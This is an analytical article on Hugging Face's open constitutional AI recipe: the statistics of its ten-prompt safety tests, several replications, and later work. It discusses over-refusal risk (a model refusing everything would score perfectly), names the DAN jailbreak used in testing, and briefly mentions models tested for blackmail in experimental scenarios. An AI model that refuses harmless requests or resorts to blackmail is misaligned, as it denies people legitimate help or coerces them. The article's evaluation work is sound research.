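A perfect score on ten prompts is weak evidence that a model rarely fails. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) advises against the usual formula for error bars on small tests, partly because it gives a width of zero at 10/10, as if the model could never fail. The Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact method, gives the lowest true success rate at which ten successes in a row would still be plausible. At the 95% level, this is 0.025^(1/10), or about 69%. Bowyer and colleagues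 prefer the slightly narrower Wilson interval, which starts at 72%. Both intervals include 75%, so a model that gave harmful answers to a quarter of such prompts could still have scored 10/10.

Comparisons between models are a little more informative, because every model answered the same prompts. A paired test ignores the prompts on which two models did equally well. Without a jailbreak or system prompt, the Anthropic-style model beat the baseline on five prompts and lost on none. If the models were equally safe, each of those five prompts would be as likely to favor one model as the other, and the chance of all five favoring the same model would be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 0.06, just above the conventional significance threshold of 0.05.

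The same calculation works for the other columns. Where neither model had a perfect score, the totals do not determine which prompts the models disagreed on, so the result is a range.

| Comparison | Scores | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-style DPO and baseline, prompt alone | 10 and 5 | 0.06 |
| The same models, system prompt | 10 and 4 | 0.03 |
| The same models, jailbreak | 5 and 1 | 0.13 to 0.22 |
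| The same models, system prompt and jailbreak | 7 and 1 | 0.03 to 0.07 |
| Grok-style DPO and baseline, jailbreak | 9 and 1 | 0.01 to 0.02 |
| Grok-style DPO and Anthropic-style DPO, jailbreak | 9 and 5 | 0.13 to 0.22 |
| Grok-style DPO and Grok-style SFT, jailbreak | 9 and 7 | 0.50 to 0.63 |

The constitutional data very probably made the models safer. Every constitutional model beat the baseline in every column, which is unlikely to happen by chance, even though all the columns reuse the same ten questions. The evidence for finer distinctions is much weaker. One of the post's main findings, that the Anthropic-style model resisted the jailbreak better, rests on a difference of four answers, and the apparent benefit of DPO for the Grok-style model rests on a difference of two.

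Tests this informal are common in the field. Arawjo cites a survey of more than 400 benchmark papers, only 16% of which reported any statistics. But ten prompts is few even for a small evaluation. Arawjo's software, which was written for small samples, does not report statistics on fewer than 15 items.

The tests also have weaknesses that more prompts would not fix. The authors scored the answers themselves and gave no written criteria, though they published every answer for others to check. The test prompts come from the same collection as the training prompts, so they measure safety on the kinds of request used in training. Nearly all the evidence on jailbreaks concerns a single one, DAN. Hugging Face showed one comparison with GPT-4 on another jailbreak, but said the comparison was cherry-picked.

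The most serious gap is that the team didn't test whether the models refused harmless requests. A model that refused everything would score 10/10 in all four columns. Such a model would do badly on MT-Bench, but MT-Bench measures general ability in areas such as writing, maths and coding, and a model can do well there while refusing harmless questions that sound dangerous. The training data makes this a real risk, because it includes demonstrations like the one in which the model withdrew even the harmless office pranks. Some of the ten prompts also have a safe and useful answer. Someone who asks how people break into wifi networks may want to protect their own, and a good reply would explain how to secure it, but that reply would score no higher than a flat refusal.

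## What happened when others used the recipe

Hugging Face published enough for anyone to repeat its experiment, but nobody seems to have published a full replication with the same models, data and tests. Three small projects came closest. A student regenerated the critiques and revisions on one GPU, Moodley and Kapros ran Hugging Face's training scripts on a smaller model, and a Hugging Face user repeated only the DPO stage. Other developers have worked on the same idea using little or nothing from Hugging Face's files.

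### Matching the principle to the answer

The student, a participant in a course on AI alignment, started from a flaw in constitutional AI. Anthropic picked principles at random, so a question about theft can be paired with a principle about sexism. The student asked Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3, a later version of Hugging Face's generator, how to steal an iPhone from an Apple store. The model condemned theft and then gave a four-step plan that included creating a distraction. When given a principle about misogyny, it wrote that there was no direct gender bias, though someone might take "distraction" as a hint at using a woman to draw attention. The revision described the distraction a little differently and kept all four steps. The recipe would train a model to imitate that plan and mark it "chosen".

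By the student's count, eight of Anthropic's 16 principles cover harm in general. If only half of the principles suit a prompt, one random draw picks an unsuitable principle half the time, while four draws all pick unsuitable ones only one time in 16. Anthropic revised each answer four times and Hugging Face apparently only once, so the open recipe is more likely to revise an answer without using any suitable principle.

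As a remedy, the student had the model pick up to three labels for its first answer, such as "illegal" or "sexist", from a list of 13. A script then drew a principle p with these odds:

```
odds(p) = |C_p| × log(13 / |M_p|) × max log(16 / n_a)
```

- M_p is the set of labels that principle p covers.
- C_p is the part of that set that the model picked.
- n_a is the number of principles that cover label a, and the maximum is over the labels in C_p.

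The logarithms make narrow principles and rarely covered labels more likely to come up. A principle with no matching label has zero chance, so one that covers only sexism could not come up for the iPhone answer, which the model labelled harmful, unethical and illegal.

The student trained three versions. The standard one used random principles. The contextual one used matched principles and dropped the examples for which the model had picked no label, about 60% of them all. The mixed one kept those examples and gave them random principles. Each training stage began with 3,000 prompts from Hugging Face's cai-conversation-harmless, plus 800 general examples from UltraChat or UltraFeedback. The student could train on a single GPU on Google Colab, a service that provides machines through the browser, by using a copy of the model compressed to 4 bits per weight.

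For safety, the student reused Hugging Face's ten test prompts, system prompt and DAN jailbreak. GPT-4o graded MT-Bench.

| Model | Prompt alone | System prompt | Jailbreak | Both | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, SFT only | 9/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 5.58 |
| Standard, SFT and DPO | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 6.01 |
| Contextual, SFT only | 10/10 | 10/10 | 5/10 | 7/10 | 5.35 |
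| Contextual, SFT and DPO | 10/10 | 10/10 | 4/10 | 6/10 | 5.81 |
| Mixed, SFT only | 10/10 | 10/10 | 9/10 | 10/10 | 5.74 |
| Mixed, SFT and DPO | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 6.15 |
| Untouched instruct model | 6/10 | 8/10 | 2/10 | 5/10 | 6.62 |

The student's standard model withstood the jailbreak on all ten prompts, whereas Hugging Face's Anthropic-style model withstood it on five. The share of constitutional examples in the training data probably matters. They made up 79% of the student's standard training data, but at most a tenth of Hugging Face's SFT data. Such a high share also makes the model more likely to refuse everything, and the student did not test harmless requests either.

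The model trained with matched principles was less safe than the standard one, which surprised the student. After DPO, the contextual model resisted the jailbreak on four of the ten prompts, while the standard model resisted it on all ten (p ≈ 0.03 on the paired test). But the contextual model had only about 1,200 constitutional examples per stage. The mixed version, which had matched principles and the full amount of data, did about as well as the standard one, so the missing data explains the result better than the matching does. Examples whose first answer already looked harmless seem worth keeping, at least for SFT, where the model can still learn by imitating a good refusal.

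The fall on MT-Bench from 6.62 to 6.01 may be an alignment tax, but the student's baseline was Mistral AI's finished chat model, and further fine-tuning in compressed form, with so few general examples, could have lowered its score whatever the other examples contained. Hugging Face found no alignment tax, and its baseline differed from its other models only in the constitutional data.

The student also tried using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to label the answers. It missed some that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information, and with stricter instructions it flagged harmless ones, so the student went back to labelling them by hand. The two versions that lost a point both lost it on the question about hacking wifi, where the student could have labelled the answer either way.

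A reader of the write-up who was struggling to get llm-swarm working asked for the student's setup. The student had not used the tool because there was only one GPU, so there was nothing to distribute.

### Partial reruns of the training

Moodley and Kapros skipped generation and trained on Hugging Face's finished dataset, using scripts from the company's alignment handbook. They had four or five hours a week for a month. Their model was SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct, about a quarter the size of Mistral 7B, and they cut each dataset to 5% in the configuration file. Even so, to fit the training onto a GPU with 24 GB of memory, they needed QLoRA, which stores the model's weights in 4-bit form and trains only small matrices added to them.

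They left evaluation to a later post, but their model cards contain some results. In the card for one DPO model, *smollm2-17b-dpo-cai-v1*, the user moodlep recorded a held-out loss of 0.6931 and an average margin of 0.0002. A model that had learned nothing would have the same loss, and this one ranked only 43% of pairs correctly. The most likely cause is the learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which may be too low for QLoRA's small matrices in a run of about 260 steps. This run made one pass over the data while the one in the blog post made two, so they may be different models. Still, anyone who follows the scripts can end up with a model that is labeled as trained with DPO and constitutional AI but has barely changed.

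The cards for the SFT stage are harder to interpret. In moodlep, *smollm2-1.7b-instr-sft-cai*, the held-out loss is 1.26 after 100 steps, with no starting value for comparison. Moodley's 7-billion-parameter attempt, which shares the name *mistral-7b-sft-constitutional-ai* with Hugging Face's own model, has a training loss of 8.23, about eight times its held-out loss of 1.02. The run combined eight small batches in each step, so the software probably added up the eight losses instead of averaging them.

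The Hugging Face user gx-ai-architect reran DPO on eight GPUs. Judging by the log, the run used about 8,250 preference pairs, roughly a tenth of the two datasets combined. If the user used a tenth of each dataset, about a quarter of the pairs were constitutional. In the official run, the share was under a tenth if Hugging Face used all of UltraFeedback.

| Run | Stage | Held-out loss | Pairs ranked correctly | Average margin |
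|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Late in second pass | 0.55 | 70% | 2.55 |
| Rerun | End | 0.61 | 68% | 3.70 |
| Official | Late in second pass | 0.54 | 66% | 3.14 |
| Official | End | 0.63 | 67% | 4.67 |

The rerun overfitted in its third pass, as the official run did. Both logs give accuracy in steps of a quarter of a percentage point, which suggests it was measured on 400 pairs, with a margin of error of almost five points. Within that margin, the rerun matched the Hugging Face result with an eighth of the data. But gx-ai-architect published no MT-Bench or safety scores, so the rerun confirms how the training behaves but does not test the claims about the finished models.

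On 27 March 2024, the user JingtongSu opened issue 145 in the GitHub repository for Hugging Face's handbook, titled "Constitutional AI models do not achieve MT-Bench scores as reported". It was still open in June. A shortfall of a few tenths would not be surprising, since H4's own scores for two similar models differed by 0.39.

A month earlier, in issue 125, the user AlexiaJM had reported that the handbook's SFT and DPO scripts did not apply the chat template, the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Such a fault could lower a chat model's scores, but the issue concerns the scripts in general and has no established link to the MT-Bench complaint.

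### Collapse in a small Llama model

The best-known warning about constitutional AI in small models comes from a separate replication. Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, trained Meta's Llama 3-8B on 10,000 of its own revisions. She then used GPT-4o as the AI judge, a role Hugging Face had dropped. She discarded the 3% of pairs on which GPT-4o had no clear preference and ran DPO on 5,000 of the rest.

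The model gave harmful answers to 42% of the harmful requests in HEx-PHI, down from 71% (this share is called the attack success rate). But its average MT-Bench score also fell, from 6.05 to 5.46. Most of that loss came in the second turn of the conversations, where the score dropped by one point, compared with 0.2 in the first. Zhang describes no general chat data in either constitutional stage, and her examples are single questions with single answers, which may be why the score fell most on follow-up questions. Hugging Face mixed in UltraChat and UltraFeedback to prevent that kind of loss.

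The finished model also repeated lines like "Have a great day! :)" over and over at the end of some answers. Zhang called this model collapse, which usually means the decline of models trained on generated text over successive rounds. She traced the repetition to the revisions, many of which contained repeated emojis, and argued that a model of this size cannot distinguish such noise from content. In her view, the ability to self-improve emerges only in larger models.

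The emojis are a plausible cause, but the evidence does not establish the conclusion about size, because Zhang did not train a larger model on the same data or the same model on clean data. Hugging Face's model was slightly smaller and the company reported no such loops, though it had shown its generator examples of clean revisions and mixed the revisions with ordinary chat.

In her 2026 follow-up, Zhang moved towards blaming the data. She had GPT-4o-mini remove the noise from about 22,000 responses and told it not to make any answer more or less willing to help. It cleaned the revisions before SFT, then the new answers before GPT-4o judged them, so that leftover noise could not re-enter through DPO. Training was stable. The share of pairs that the model ranked correctly rose from 32% to 68%, and the chosen answers became more likely, whereas in Hugging Face's run they became much less likely.

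Stable training is weak evidence that the loops are gone, because Zhang found the original collapse in the model's output. She prepared tests of repetition, helpfulness and safety for the new model but reported no scores from them. She also did not train a model on the uncleaned data for comparison.

Zhang credits only Anthropic's prompts and principles and does not mention the open recipe, but she may have used some of Hugging Face's code. The name of her cleaned dataset, cai-conversation-dev1741383363-gpt-cleaned, is a weak hint of this because it begins like the name of Hugging Face's dataset. The digits, read as a computer timestamp, give 7 March 2025.

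### Eight languages and a doubt about critiques

In *Multilingual Constitutional AI*, Bevan (2024) borrowed only the demonstrations from the recipe. He worked with Mistral-Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, in eight languages including Arabic, Hindi and Serbian. His 7,000 red-teaming prompts were labeled by type of harm, and he inserted those labels into Anthropic's principles. This avoids the mismatch in the iPhone example, because each critique addresses a harm that the prompt is known to involve.

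Bevan generated the data with a version of the model from which another developer had removed the ability to refuse, and trained the base model on a mix with 15% constitutional data. GPT-4o then judged answers to 600 held-out prompts:

| Model | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Baseline, SFT on general data | 31% |
| Critique and revision, SFT and DPO | 25% |
| Revision without critique, SFT and DPO | 14% |
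| Mistral AI's own chat version | 25% |

With 600 prompts, the gap between 31% and 14% is far too large to be chance. Some of it may come from DPO itself, because the baseline had only SFT. Bevan did not measure helpfulness, so some may also come from unnecessary refusals.

Dropping the critique improved the result, whereas Bai and colleagues found that critiques help small models. Bevan suspected that the quality of his data explained the difference. Even with Hugging Face's demonstrations, which he had machine-translated, the model began some revisions with remarks like "Sure, here's the revised response", and did so much more often when it had written a critique first. His filters could not catch every case. A critique can improve a revision's content while making such remarks more likely, so developers using the recipe would do well to generate a small batch with critiques and another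 without, and read both.

### Open constitutional training since late 2025

Later projects have moved away from plain refusal. *Open Character Training* (2025) provides the first open implementation of character training, which shapes an assistant's personality and values. It combines constitutional AI with dialogues where the model reflects on itself. The project covers three open models and 11 personas, and all the weights are public. The trained characters were more robust than those produced by prompting or by activation steering, which alters a model's internal signals as it runs. Hugging Face's sarcastic model was an early, rough attempt at character training, with one persona and two principles.

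Others have also changed where the principles come from. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) cites Apertus, a model that the Swiss AI Initiative aligned with principles based on Swiss constitutional values. In *Beyond Preferences* (2026), the principles come from people's stated reasons and values, and survey participants overwhelmingly preferred the resulting constitution to one from an earlier method. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote four constitutions from different ethical systems and fine-tuned a helpful-only model on the revisions to study whether training on narrow safety tasks improves behaviour more broadly.

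*Thomson* (2026) describes the preference data most similar to Hugging Face's, used in a stage called "Constitutional DPO". Again the revised answer is "chosen" and the original "rejected", but human experts edit some of the answers and check each revision against the constitution, while three open models rewrite the rest. Training makes one pass over the data instead of three, and an added loss term rewards the model for keeping the chosen answers likely. These changes address the main weaknesses of the 2024 version: unchecked revisions, overfitting after the first pass, and chosen answers that became less likely. However, the expert editing brings back some of the human labour that constitutional AI was meant to save.

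Other researchers have introduced the constitution earlier, during midtraining, the stage between general pretraining and fine-tuning. According to the University of Oxford, their models were less prone to blackmail in experimental scenarios and lost little capability, but some benefits faded under pressure or when values conflicted.

### Computing needs in practice

| Project | Work | Hardware | Time |
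|---|---|---|---|
| Moodley and Kapros | SFT, 1.7B model, about 7,000 records | One 24 GB GPU | Just over an hour |
| Moodley and Kapros | DPO, two passes over 5% of the pairs | One 24 GB GPU | About 1¼ hours |
| Bevan | Generating data from 7,000 prompts, 12B model | One A40 GPU | About 22 hours |
| Bevan | SFT, three passes over 20,000 examples | Eight A100 GPUs | About an hour |
| Bevan | DPO, one pass over 8,000 examples | Eight A100 GPUs | About an hour |

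Generation is possible on one GPU, but slow. At Bevan's speed, Hugging Face's 42,600 prompts would take about 134 hours (five and a half days), and a 7-billion-parameter model should be faster. Training at the official scale is a bigger obstacle. Hugging Face's DPO run made three passes over about 66,500 pairs. On Moodley and Kapros's setup, that would take around 30 hours even with the 1.7-billion-parameter model. The rerun by gx-ai-architect suggests most of those pairs were unnecessary, at least for ranking accuracy.

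### The state of the files

The datasets and models have outlasted the software around them. A year after the release, Moodley and Kapros could still load the data and run the handbook's constitutional configurations, but they had to install a specific version of PyTorch, the underlying library. Outside hosts still carry the models. Featherless' *HuggingFaceH4/mistral-7b-anthropic* (2024) was online in May 2026, and its *alignment-handbook/mistral-7b-sft-constitutional-ai* (2024) was online in June. Few people seem to want them, as one copy of the official DPO model card shows 66 downloads in the preceding month.

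Hugging Face's public demo, *constitutional-ai-demo*, showed only "Build error" about 11 months after the team had last changed its files. llm-swarm is dormant. According to Ecosyste.ms, Hugging Face last updated the code on 11 July 2024, five months after the release, and by autumn 2025 the project had 274 stars on GitHub and three open issues. The company has not archived it, and the MIT licence allows anyone to take it over.
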